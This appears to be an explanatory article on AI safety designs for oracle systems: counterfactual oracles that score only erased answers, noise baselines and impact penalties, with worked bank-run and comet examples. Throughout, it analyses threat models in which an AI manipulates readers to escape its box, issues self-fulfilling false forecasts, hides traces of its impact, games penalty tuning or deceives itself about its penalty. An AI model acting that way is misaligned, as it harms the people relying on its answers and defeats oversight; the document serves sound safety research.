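# Random noise and erased answers as a safety baseline for oracle AI

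## Why an oracle's answers need a baseline

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended action is to answer questions. An AI that trades shares or runs factories could do a great deal of damage if its goals turned out wrong, while an oracle only produces text or numbers and seems to leave people to decide what to do. But Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that even an AI this limited is hard to control.

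An oracle can affect the world through the people who act on its answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, count it as an advantage of question-answering systems that they "do not directly affect the world", but this leaves indirect effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the AI sits in a perfect box, with one output channel and no leaks. A capable system might still use that channel to trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control. In their deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle can choose among many outputs, at least one of them eventually leads to its release, and release carries the highest possible reward. A reward-maximising system then picks such an output, whatever the question was. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easily answers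 can manipulate people, but they assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in the easy ones too.

Even an oracle with no plan to escape poses a simpler problem if it is rewarded for accuracy and the people it makes forecasts about can read them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's share price will fall to zero within a week. The prediction may itself bankrupt the company, and the system then collects full reward for being right. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a more general incentive to make the world more predictable, which can be dangerous even when no forecast fully brings itself about. For some questions, a self-fulfilling forecast is the opposite of what the user needs. Someone who asks about future risks hopes for warnings that people heed and so prove false. *Counterfactual Planning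 in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point by contrasting self-fulfilling with self-negating prophecies.

### A bank run in numbers

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule: a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Minus the squared error is the familiar example. Write F for the quantity in question and o for the forecast. If the forecast has no effect on F, then

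E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)².

The forecaster can't change the variance, so it minimizes its expected squared error by honestly reporting E[F], the only value of o that makes the second term zero. For a yes-or-no event, F is 1 or 0, and E[F] is the probability that the event happens. If the chance of a run on a certain bank is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09, a forecast of 30% has 0.13, and a forecast of 100% has 0.90.

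Armstrong and O'Rourke note that any strictly convex, differentiable function g yields such a rule, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared error, up to a term the oracle cannot influence. Another such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With its sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train large language models.

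None of this survives if the forecast moves the outcome. A performative question is one whose correct answer depends on which answer the oracle announces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, make the bank into such a question. A newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a run, and readers use it in deciding whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of o, the chance of a run is

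f(o) = o − 1.5 (o − 0.1)(o − 0.6)(o − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are still exactly right after the paper prints them. These self-consistent answers are the fixed points of f. The expected squared error is now f(o)(1 − f(o)) + (f(o) − o)², and both terms depend on the forecast o.

| Forecast printed | Chance of a run afterwards | Uncertainty about the outcome | Error in the forecast, squared | Expected squared error |
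|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The forecast with the best expected score is that the bank will certainly fail. This is slightly false, which adds a penalty of 0.003, but it makes the outcome so much less uncertain that the total penalty is well below that of any self-consistent answer. Compared with printing 10%, it improves the forecaster's expected score by 0.036 and raises the chance of a run from one in ten to nearly certain. Requiring self-consistent answers would not help much, because the score is the same for 10% and 90% and so doesn't favour the forecast after which the bank probably survives.

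A better scoring rule can do little to fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, there is a case where the only self-consistent answer is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast can influence them, some rules can force the answer as close to self-consistency as desired. But under these rules the incentive for accuracy must vary exponentially across the range of probabilities, so it is very strong in one region and almost absent in another. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Changing the training procedure works better. Methods that hold the outcome fixed while they adjust the forecast can settle on self-consistent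 answers without favoring one over another. Which answer they reach then depends on factors such as the starting point, and for the bank it could still be 90%.

Social scientists have long asked why several answers should exist. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who doubted in 1928 that anyone could predict social events in public, and to the replies of 1954. In those replies, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public prediction exists under suitable conditions. Heitzig worries that more than one answer may be self-consistent, in which case whatever picks one of them makes a decision about the world that the person asking never authorised.

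How far this applies to a real system depends on its training. The bank example assumes a forecaster that knows f. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system trained on labels its answers could not affect will keep answering as if it had no influence, even if it does. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a 2019 forum post, Armstrong says the danger depends on how self-confirming the strange predictions are compared with mundane ones, and on whether the AI can explore well enough to find them. Those are questions about capability, and a safeguard that relies on the oracle's limited ability gets weaker as oracles improve.

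### The situation without the answer

The newspaper's forecast can always affect the outcome it predicts. A baseline is a situation where it can't, because the AI's real answer is absent. Designers either compare the AI against this situation or score it there. Suppose the chance of a run is 5% on days when the paper prints no forecast. (This figure is an extra assumption, because the formula has no value for that case.) If the forecaster is scored only on such days, a forecast of 5% has an expected squared error of 0.0475, while a forecast of 100%, previously the best available, now has the highest expected error of any forecast, 0.95.

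The 5% is a counterfactual answer, meaning that it describes what would happen if some fact were different, in this case if nobody read the forecast. Once the paper prints 5% and people read it, the formula puts the chance of a run at 8.5%.

A baseline must specify how the answer came to be missing. "Imagine that the AI had said nothing" leaves open why it said nothing and how people interpreted the silence. In a forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong proposed passing the AI's output through a random event that has a small chance of erasing it. The question "what if there had been no output?" then becomes "what if the random event had erased the output?", an ordinary question about a physical process to which an AI can assign probabilities.

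### Noise, erasure and the random pick

Designs in this family use randomness for three purposes, which are easy to confuse because all three involve something random in place of a missing answer.

The noise baseline is used for AIs with an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the AI's goal when the AI makes the world differ from a baseline. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), the baseline is a world where the AI was never turned on. Any coherent message would immediately reveal that the AI had been turned on, so a separate system would send a random message over the same output channel if the AI stayed off. The penalty compares the two worlds with the message held the same in both. This controls side channels, the ways the AI affects the world other than through the content of its message. It does not restrict the content, which Armstrong and Levinstein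 say "can still be very dangerous".

After a counterfactual oracle answers, a random event decides whether the answer is erased. If it is, nobody reads it, and an automatic system scores it to determine the oracle's reward. Otherwise it is a live answer, which people read and which earns the oracle nothing. This design controls the motive behind the content of the answers, because the oracle cannot gain from anything its readers do, but it leaves side channels open. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box is secure and that nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer, but the design itself doesn't ensure either condition.

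The random-pick baseline suits recommendations from a fixed list, such as a thousand stocks. It compares the world in which the AI selects an item with one in which the item is selected at random. This is meant to control how far a recommendation departs from an ordinary choice. The AI may make a lucky outcome more likely, but a random draw should have been able to produce that outcome too. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a random pick differently, to measure how well an oracle chooses among research projects. They suggest funding the oracle's favourite together with a project drawn at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its favourite does.

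A designer also has to know whether the random event must ever happen. In the noise baseline it doesn't have to, because the AI itself estimates the penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance that the AI stays off to be tiny. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, erasures must actually happen sometimes, since the oracle has no other source of reward. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* confines erasures to the model in which the AI plans. A random pick can stay hypothetical, as with the stocks, or cost real money, as with the second research project.

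### From reduced impact to disinterested predictors

Most of these devices go back to Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His 2012 post used a random erasure to define impact, not yet to score forecasts. A second post, *Reduced impact AI* (2013), added the output channel and a noisy gas whose fluctuations would type the message if the AI failed to start. His two 2017 papers followed, one with Benjamin Levinstein on low impact and one with Xavier O'Rourke on oracles. In 2019 researchers redrew the counterfactual oracle as a causal diagram, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains with a coin toss that decides whether people read the answer or the oracle can earn reward. That October, contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, including John_Maxwell (2019) in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, debated whether a predictor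 needs some self-awareness before it makes self-fulfilling prophecies. In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how scoring rules affect performative forecasts. According to Heitzig, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors suggested in 2024 that an oracle be asked only counterfactual questions. The design for "Scientist AI", a predictor meant to have no goals, followed in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train it on a fixed body of data and let no consequence of its deployed answers, read or unread, serve as a training signal. *AI Safety* (2026) has such a predictor supervise other systems by estimating the likely consequences of actions they propose. This programme must still handle performative questions, which can have several self-consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to separate code with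 explicit, audited criteria, while Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values, fixed by a rule laid down in advance, so that nobody has to choose.

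## Comparing the AI with a noise source on the same output channel

Armstrong designed the noise baseline for an AI that is supposed to affect the world only through a single message. The example in *Reduced impact AI* is a comet on course for Earth. Governments have built a laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but they don't have enough data to aim, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI's goal is a crude "save all humans", and it isn't seriously confined. Armstrong wants it to send the coordinates and then switch itself off, without doing anything else.

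### The switch and the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's goal as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the reward for doing the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. u is bounded and its maximum is easy to approach, so the AI gains little by accepting a large R to do the task slightly better.

R compares the world with one where the AI never started. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects often uses some form of inaction as its baseline. Inaction can mean never starting, or it can mean stopping partway through a task. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats the example of a self-driving car that stops acting as it enters a bend and crashes. The car would not have been on the road if it had never started.

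To make "never started" a definite event, Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The penalty uses only probabilities conditional on X or on ¬X, which don't depend on how likely ¬X is, so the designers can make a failed start as rare as they like. The AI has to take seriously a world in which it doesn't exist, so Armstrong forbids it to conclude from its own existence that X must have happened.

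The AI runs in a closed room for an hour, after which it is overwritten and the room is shaken vigorously. The room is closed so that outsiders can't see the AI start. If the press could watch, the start itself would make the two worlds visibly different, and nothing the AI did afterwards could remove the difference.

Even so, the worlds will never match atom for atom. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so it has a probability of zero, or nearly zero, under either X or ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe worlds coarsely, by a long list of measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions or billions of these. If V stands for one full set of values, the penalty is

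R = max over V of |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|.

The AI estimates both probabilities from its own beliefs, so nobody has to measure them. This also means that unforeseeable effects don't change the penalty. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large, but the AI could not have foreseen it, so its two estimates stay the same.

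Choosing the measurements is hard. They can include the whole county's electricity use, but not the AI's own. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* warns that things nobody cares about, such as heat dissipation and the positions of air molecules, could dominate a measure of impact. Coarse descriptions reduce this problem but don't remove it, as Naiff and Goel show with another of Armstrong's examples. An AI might calculate that it has nudged the Earth very slightly, and that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. So whoever chooses the measurements has to take into account what people value, which is part of the work a general penalty was meant to save.

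The maximum in the formula also has a weakness. With billions of measurements, any complete set of values is extremely improbable, so the difference for any one V can be tiny even when the worlds have nothing in common. If the AI moved the world from a million equally likely descriptions to a million others, R would be 0.000001. *The mathematics of reduced impact* instead sums the differences over all descriptions, and that sum would be as large as possible here. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their maximum, and anyone building this should probably use one.

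### Why the comparison needs noise

This penalty blocks good effects along with bad ones. The planet's survival depends on correct coordinates, so providing them has about as large an impact as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein add that even the news that an AI had done something might change economic policy or the later development of AI. The AI may then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

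Their way out is to hold the message fixed. Call the message O. The new penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V|X,O) − P(V|¬X,O)|.

The comparison tests whether someone who already knew the message would learn anything more about the future by finding out that the AI had been running. The message's effects appear in both terms and cancel, leaving only the effects the AI had through other channels.

The second term is where noise comes in. By the definition of conditional probability,

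P(V|¬X,O) = P(V and O|¬X) / P(O|¬X).

If the channel produced no output whenever the AI failed to start, P(O|¬X) would be zero and the fraction would be undefined. The noise source, here a gas that types at random, prevents this. If all n-bit messages are equally likely, it types any particular one with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 40 bits. The numerator contains the same factor, because V and O can occur together only if the noise source has typed O, so the two cancel.

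Daniel Dewey pointed out a gap in this. Anyone who saw forty bits of perfect coordinates, and knew that the start signal had failed, would suspect that the AI had started anyway rather than that a gas had typed them. If there were one chance in a billion that the AI had started some other way, perhaps through a cosmic ray, and it would then certainly send O, that explanation would be about 1,100 times more likely than the noise. The "baseline" would then be a world with a running AI in it, so a running AI that took over would incur little penalty. Armstrong fixes this by replacing O in the second term with Õ, which means the same message, typed by the gas and by nothing else. The formula in Armstrong and Levinstein has a plain O in both places, so an implementer has to restore the distinction.

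One reader of *Reduced impact AI* thought that even this might not be enough, since something could be controlling the gas. A 100-byte message has about one chance in 10²⁴¹ of arising by accident. It is more plausible that aliens are playing a prank or that the AI lives in a simulation, and an AI that believed this might calculate its impact on a very strange world. The reader suggested asking for one bit at a time, or specifying that nothing had manipulated the noise, but did not know how to formalise the latter. Short messages help in any case, because they are more likely to arise by accident, so fewer odd explanations can compete with chance.

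### A forty-bit message to the laser

To see what the two penalties do, suppose the coarse description has only four values: Earth survives and nothing else goes wrong; Earth survives but something has seized the world's computer networks; Earth survives but loses a city; or the comet hits. Let u be the chance that Earth survives, and set μ = 10. If the AI fails to start, the noise source sends random coordinates, and the chance that the comet doesn't hit is negligible.

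| What the AI does | u | R, message ignored | U, message ignored | R, message held fixed | U, message held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends good coordinates and stops | 0.99 | 0.99 | −8.9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sends good coordinates and seizes the networks to protect the laser | 0.999 | 0.999 | −9.0 | 0.999 | −9.0 |
| Sends coordinates that split the comet, so that a fragment destroys a city | 0.995 | 0.995 | −9.0 | 0 | 0.995 |

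The AI does best by sending gibberish if the comparison with the noise source ignores the message. Good coordinates incur no penalty when the comparison holds the message fixed. The probability that the noise source types them and Earth survives is 0.99 × 2⁻⁴⁰. Dividing by 2⁻⁴⁰, the probability that it types them, gives a 0.99 chance of survival, the same as with the AI running. Seizing the networks still incurs a large penalty, because no message typed by the noise source would have done that.

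But the best option in the last column is now the one that destroys a city. The coordinates would do the same damage if noise had produced them, so the damage counts as part of the message and R is zero. Leaving the content unrestricted allows messages like this one. When a reader raised a similar case, Armstrong answered that an AI told to save all humans would gain nothing from it. That is fair, but the protection then comes from u, and the penalty was meant to make a crude u safe. He claimed no more for the method than that it makes the output channel "the only unsafe part of the system".

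*Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, raises the same objection to any rule that exempts the consequences of doing the task. If the task is to paint all cars pink, the rule should allow people to notice that their cars are pink, but the exemption would also allow paint made of nanomachines that keep replicating. Separating the two seems to require judging which consequences are bad.

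Another reader asked what the scheme adds to an ordinary sealed box with one output wire. Armstrong admitted that, for the moment, it differs little from a really good box. With an ordinary box, engineers have to think of every leak through which the AI might act, such as sound waves and stray radio signals, and a cleverer AI will find more of them. The penalty gives the AI its own reason to close these leaks, so in principle the box gets more secure as the AI gets more capable.

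The designer must still define the channel precisely. O has to include everything from which people may legitimately learn that the AI ran. If a camera shows them the AI at work, O must include the camera feed, or the AI will incur a penalty for being seen. But each addition also creates another route that the penalty doesn't cover. Even a single wire can carry more than the coordinates if the AI can vary the timing of its pulses, so Armstrong's readers wanted O to be as narrow as the task allows.

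### Hiding the traces

Instead of comparing a list of measurements, *Reduced impact AI* looks for evidence. Take a slice of the future fifty years from now, and let S be a slightly noisy record of every particle in it. If an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could study S and still not tell whether the AI had ever run, the AI had very little impact. The AI cannot know S, and it is not that reasoner, so it estimates what the reasoner would find. Its penalty is the expected value of the ratio

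P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B),

where B is what was known about the world beforehand. A ratio close to 1 means that S holds hardly any evidence either way.

The ideal reasoner might be good enough to always detect the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give it a random share ρ of the data and record the smallest share at which the expected ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10. An AI that had rebuilt the planet would be detectable from a tiny sample, while one with subtler effects would require far more data. As published, this measure increases when the AI is harder to detect, so it needs to be reversed (1 − ρ would work) before it is subtracted as a penalty.

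Measuring the AI's impact by the evidence it leaves gives it a reason to destroy that evidence. One reader imagined an AI that runs amok for 49 years and spends the fiftieth restoring everything. Armstrong replied that it would have to fool an intelligence greater than itself. It would need to recreate the art, buildings and people that would otherwise have existed, and overtake the light that had already left for other stars. Mirrors around the solar system could stop the light, but the mirrors would also have to be hidden. He also liked the idea of extending the measured time slice to cover a span of years, so that a brief clean-up would not be enough.

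The same reader later proposed a better version, in which the AI could choose coordinates that turn the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth, blocking the view from outside for 49 years. Armstrong called this interesting but did not discuss it further. The dust is exempt because it results from the message, so the AI can use the permitted channel to make the forbidden ones harder to see. Closing side channels therefore depends, to some extent, on what the message may say.

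An AI may also undo its effects without hiding anything. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes experiments in which an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so a penalty for departing from that outcome can lead the agent to put the vase back after collecting its reward. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. Comparing the AI with noise that produced the same message removes this incentive for anything the message causes. If the AI sends a recipe for a cure, patients also recover in the world where noise typed that recipe, so killing people would make the actual world less like that one. The AI still has reason to reverse side effects that the message doesn't cause, even when people have come to rely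 on them.

### People who press the switch again

If the AI failed to start, people would probably see gibberish on the screen and run it again. The baseline would then contain the same AI doing the same things an hour later, so R would be close to zero even for a takeover. Arbital describes a similar problem with two AIs that can stand in for each other. Each calculates that the other would have done the job anyway, so it counts its own impact as almost nothing.

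People might also react to the improbability itself. Engineers who see something that was supposed to happen once in a billion starts may decide that all their models are wrong. In a 2015 post, *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong proposes an extra stage, Y, which the start signal must pass before it reaches X. Y blocks the signal one time in a hundred, and people cannot tell the two failures apart. If X fails with probability ε, then someone who finds the AI off should think Y was responsible with probability of about 1 − 100ε. If ε is one in a million, that is 99.99%. People can plan for a fault as common as Y's, for example by committing in advance not to try again immediately. The AI still defines its baseline by the rare failure at X, but people respond to that failure as they would to the common one at Y.

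This mostly matters for the first version of the penalty. Once the message is held fixed, the comparison is with the extremely unlikely world in which the noise happened to produce good coordinates. Nobody in that world sees gibberish, so nobody has a reason to restart the AI unless something else shows that it is off.

### How large a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein don't trust the obvious way to choose μ, which is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. The designers might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then skip over the safe range into the dangerous one with the next step.

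This happens in the comet example if the penalty ignores the message. For each of the three options that save the Earth, R equals u, so U is u(1 − μ). Above μ = 1 the AI sends gibberish, and just below 1 it chooses the option with the highest u, seizing the networks, so no setting is safe. With the message held fixed, seizing the networks scores lower than good coordinates whenever μ is above about 0.01. The range of μ that works is so wide because good coordinates have a penalty of exactly zero in the example. A real AI would have some small predictable effects just by running, so a large enough μ would again stop it from doing anything, and nobody knows how large that is.

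Lowering μ step by step has other drawbacks. An AI that understood the procedure might do nothing at the high settings so that people would lower μ further. Armstrong thought a separate device could block this kind of reasoning. Naiff and Goel raise a problem that seems harder to solve. People may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI can foresee long-term effects that they cannot.

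The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, fails on complete descriptions of the world. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and since ¬X is certain in one world and impossible in the other, the result is infinite whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a bounded measure instead, but leave open whether that works.

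*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies AIs trained to stay close to a trusted base policy, and notes that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy is finite, any outcome that is impossible under the policy remains impossible. A limit on the total difference in probability gives no such guarantee. Suppose an AI creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe whose probability in the baseline is 10⁻¹². The largest difference in probability is 0.01, which looks harmless. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken over coarse descriptions so that it stays finite, is about 0.2. The expected ratio from *Reduced impact AI* is around 10⁸. Arbital warns against ratios because, when the denominator can come close to zero, the AI may spend all its effort on reducing tiny chances of a huge penalty. Of the three measures, the divergence over coarse descriptions looks like the most sensible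 compromise, though nobody seems to have tried it in this design.

All these measures depend on the AI calculating its own penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI could change its probability estimates when it modifies itself, especially if a careless definition refers to "the output of that box over there", which anyone can tamper with. Naiff and Goel think the AI has a stronger incentive to deceive itself here than with ordinary rewards, because once it believes its impact is low, it is free to pursue its real goals in the world.

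### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also seek a large benefit without exempting the message. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid, with Alice supplying the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Alice's goal counts only worlds where Bob's signal was scrambled or Bob never started. In those worlds the laser misses no matter what Alice sends, so sending the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Alice sends it because its task is to get x right. Bob does the same with y. In reality both signals arrive, and the laser hits the asteroid.

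This involves no deception. Alice may be practically certain that Bob is running, but its goal gives no weight to worlds where Bob is running. Because the penalty now covers the message's content, Alice has a reason not to hide anything harmful in the coordinate.

The flaw is that the worlds Alice ignores include the real one. Alice could build a helper, such as a robot, that sends the right coordinate if Bob's signal is scrambled and does something terrible if it isn't. Under the assumption in Alice's goal, the robot is harmless and incurs no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein meet the same difficulty when they ask whether an AI could learn a general concept of low impact under one assumption and apply it under another. The rule "if ¬X, nothing happens; if X, a nuclear war starts" is low-impact as long as ¬X holds. The rule looks contrived, but they know of no easy test that separates contrived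 concepts from natural ones. One possible repair is to require that even a superintelligent observer could not tell from Alice's output that Bob's state had affected it. This condition is demanding, and it is unclear how to enforce it.

The example also requires both AIs to stay where they are. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to explain away the sight of the other, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the scheme is needed. She argued that a safe oracle for mathematics could find the coordinates if it had a formal model of the laser and the asteroid. If no such model exists, the AI must work out the physics itself, and "correct x-coordinate" might be dangerous through an unintended mechanism.

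### Christiano's five cases

In Armstrong's *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015), a chatbot takes the place of the noise, so that a coherent message from the channel is no longer a miracle. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that one comparison was doing two jobs and that it would be more direct to separate them. He proposed drawing one of five cases at random:

| Case | Probability | What happens |
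|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Nobody runs the AI |
| B | 1% | The AI runs, and its output goes into the shredder |
| C | 1% | The AI and a person each write an output; an evaluator sees the AI's, and then both are shredded |
| D | 1% | The same, except that the evaluator sees the person's |
| E | 96% | People use the AI's output as intended |

The first penalty depends on how well a hypothetical observer could tell case A from case B. Nobody reads anything in either case, so any difference must come from running the AI, and the penalty measures only the side effects of doing so. The second penalty depends on how well the evaluator can tell C from D. It measures how far the content of the AI's message departs from what a person would have written.

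The advantage of this approach over the noise baseline is that every case really occurs. In 10,000 runs, about 100 fall into each of the first four cases, so nobody has to reason about a gas that happens to output forty perfect bits. In cases C and D, a real evaluator even gives verdicts. But comparing A with B still relies on an imagined observer, and Christiano said he was not optimistic about using such machinery to prevent side effects.

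The scheme also puts some limit on the message, while the noise baseline puts none. But a large second penalty makes the AI less useful, because it then imitates a person and avoids answers, such as superhuman coordinates for a laser, that would reveal that they came from an AI. A weak evaluator would let through anything harmful that looks human. The draw must stay hidden from the AI until it has finished, since neither penalty applies in case E, where its output is used.

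## Scoring the oracle only on answers nobody reads

The noise baseline lets the AI send a harmful message as long as random noise could have produced the same one. Armstrong's work on oracles, which goes back to a puzzle about tennis, deals with why an AI might choose such a message.

Before a player's ten matches begin, a predictor must call each one a win or a loss, and it earns a point for every correct call. The player normally wins three matches in four, but looks at the calls after the second match and, if all ten are losses, becomes demoralised and loses the remaining eight. Calling ten wins earns 7.5 points on average. Calling ten losses earns 8.5 on average, half a point from the first two matches and eight from the rest, so the predictor scores more by demoralising the player.

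The puzzle came with an elaborate solution, in which the predictor reasons like an observer on the moon whose predictions cannot reach the player. Armstrong suggested a simpler one that uses a scrubber, a random device on the output channel with a tiny chance of erasing the message. The predictor tries to be right assuming that the scrubber has erased its predictions. Under that assumption the player sees no predictions, so predicting ten wins still earns 7.5 points, while predicting ten losses earns only 2.5. Because the scrubber rarely fires, people can read almost every prediction.

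Armstrong later advised designers to fit a scrubber to every oracle by default, unless the design measures accuracy by how readers react. Even then, he saw room for a variant if only the first reader's reaction counts and that reader has no contact with the outside world. In that case, the oracle can act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before the reader can talk to anyone.

### From the scrubber to a reward rule

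Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of his paper with O'Rorke, turned the scrubber into a complete procedure. He treats manipulation as a cryptography problem so that he doesn't have to guess how easily people can be persuaded. Alice questions the oracle, and an eavesdropper called Eve sees everything that Alice sees. The oracle has a secret key, and if Eve learns it, the oracle receives the highest possible reward. The key stands for an argument that would convince Alice to open the box, and Eve stands for Alice after she has heard it. The design only has to ensure that the oracle gains nothing by sending the argument, so nobody needs to know what the argument is or how long it is.

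The procedure has five steps:

1. Alice specifies a quantity F, including where and when a machine can look up its value.
2. The oracle gives its answer o, and the machine stores a copy inside the box.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with a small probability ε.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read o.
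5. If there is an erasure, nobody sees o. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the stored copy and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. That ends the episode.

In the bank example from the first section, with an erasure rate of 1%, the newspaper prints about 99 forecasts in 100 episodes, and the oracle earns nothing for any of them. In the remaining episode, the paper prints nothing, and the machine checks a week later whether there was a run and scores the forecast accordingly.

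In step 4, the episode must end before Alice reads the answer. Otherwise, Eve could learn the key in time for the oracle to collect its reward. In step 5 the episode stays open, perhaps for a year, but Eve has nothing to read.

### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Write E for the erasure and I_E for its indicator, which is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. (E followed by square brackets still means an expectation.) The reward is

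R = I_E · S(F, o).

The expected reward for giving the answer o is then

E[R | o] = P(E | o) · E[S(F, o) | E, o] + P(not E | o) · 0
= ε · E[S(F, o) | E, o]
= ε · E[S(F, o) | E].

In the last line, o appears only as the forecast under evaluation. It no longer affects the distribution of F, so this is the ordinary forecasting problem for which proper scoring rules work. The best answer is o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. With the squared error, the expected reward is

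−ε · (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²).

When people could read every forecast, the bank's forecaster improved its score by shrinking the uncertainty about the outcome. Scoring only unread forecasts makes that uncertainty a constant term in the score. The factor ε multiplies every answer's score equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best, but it determines how many scored answers there are to learn from.

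*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target forecast-invariant if its distribution is the same whatever the forecast. Such a target has exactly one correct forecast, while a target without this property may have none. For example, if people prevent an event whenever its forecast probability is above one half, and it always happens otherwise, then every forecast is wrong. When the answer is erased, these people have no forecast to react to, so the event has a definite probability that the oracle can state. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, the forecasting problem is well-posed only if the causal diagram has no open path from the forecast to the target. A counterfactual oracle therefore loses the guarantee if there is even one leak from the stored answer to the outside world.

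Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world side by side. In one, the actual world, people read the answer and it influences what happens. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends only on what happens there. They conclude that the design removes the incentive to influence the actual world, because no arrow leads from that world to the reward. The diagram relies on the same assumptions as the algebra, where each line relies on a different one.

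### A single-episode objective

The first line of the derivation gives live answers a value of zero. This is correct only if the oracle has a single-episode objective, which counts only the reward for the current question. Armstrong sets out the requirements for this in *Contest* (2019), a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. The oracle must receive its reward by the end of the episode, nobody may ask it anything else before then, and it must be motivated only to do well in that episode.

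The result can fail if the oracle cares even a little about future rewards. In the bank example, an unread false alarm of 100% scores about 0.90 worse than an honest 5%, so with an erasure rate of 1% it lowers the oracle's expected reward by about 0.009. Suppose the panic after a live false alarm makes later questions easier, lowering the expected squared error of each by 0.05. If the oracle values future rewards as much as present ones, each later question adds 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0005, to its expected reward. After 19 such questions, the total gain exceeds the loss from the false alarm. For a newspaper that publishes a daily forecast, that would take less than three weeks.

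Readers challenged Armstrong on this assumption under *Oracle paper*, the forum post announcing the work. One imagined an oracle that answers every question with the key, so that Alice eventually reads it, however often erasures happen, and the oracle gets its maximal reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before Alice reads anything, and that an oracle maximising an episodic reward gives no weight to what happens later. Asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well, he answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can make it episodic and train the oracle episodically too.

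That defines the reward, but it doesn't determine what goal a trained system pursues. One contest entrant, whose scheme built on counterfactual oracles, conceded that the scheme didn't guarantee inner alignment, meaning that training might produce a system with a different goal from the one it was trained on. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent's reward as "a kind of fiction" once training is over, because a system with frozen parameters no longer receives any. They still expect it to act as if it were maximising the reward from training. The case for a counterfactual oracle relies heavily on this expectation, since people read most of its answers, and those answers earn no reward whether they are right or wrong.

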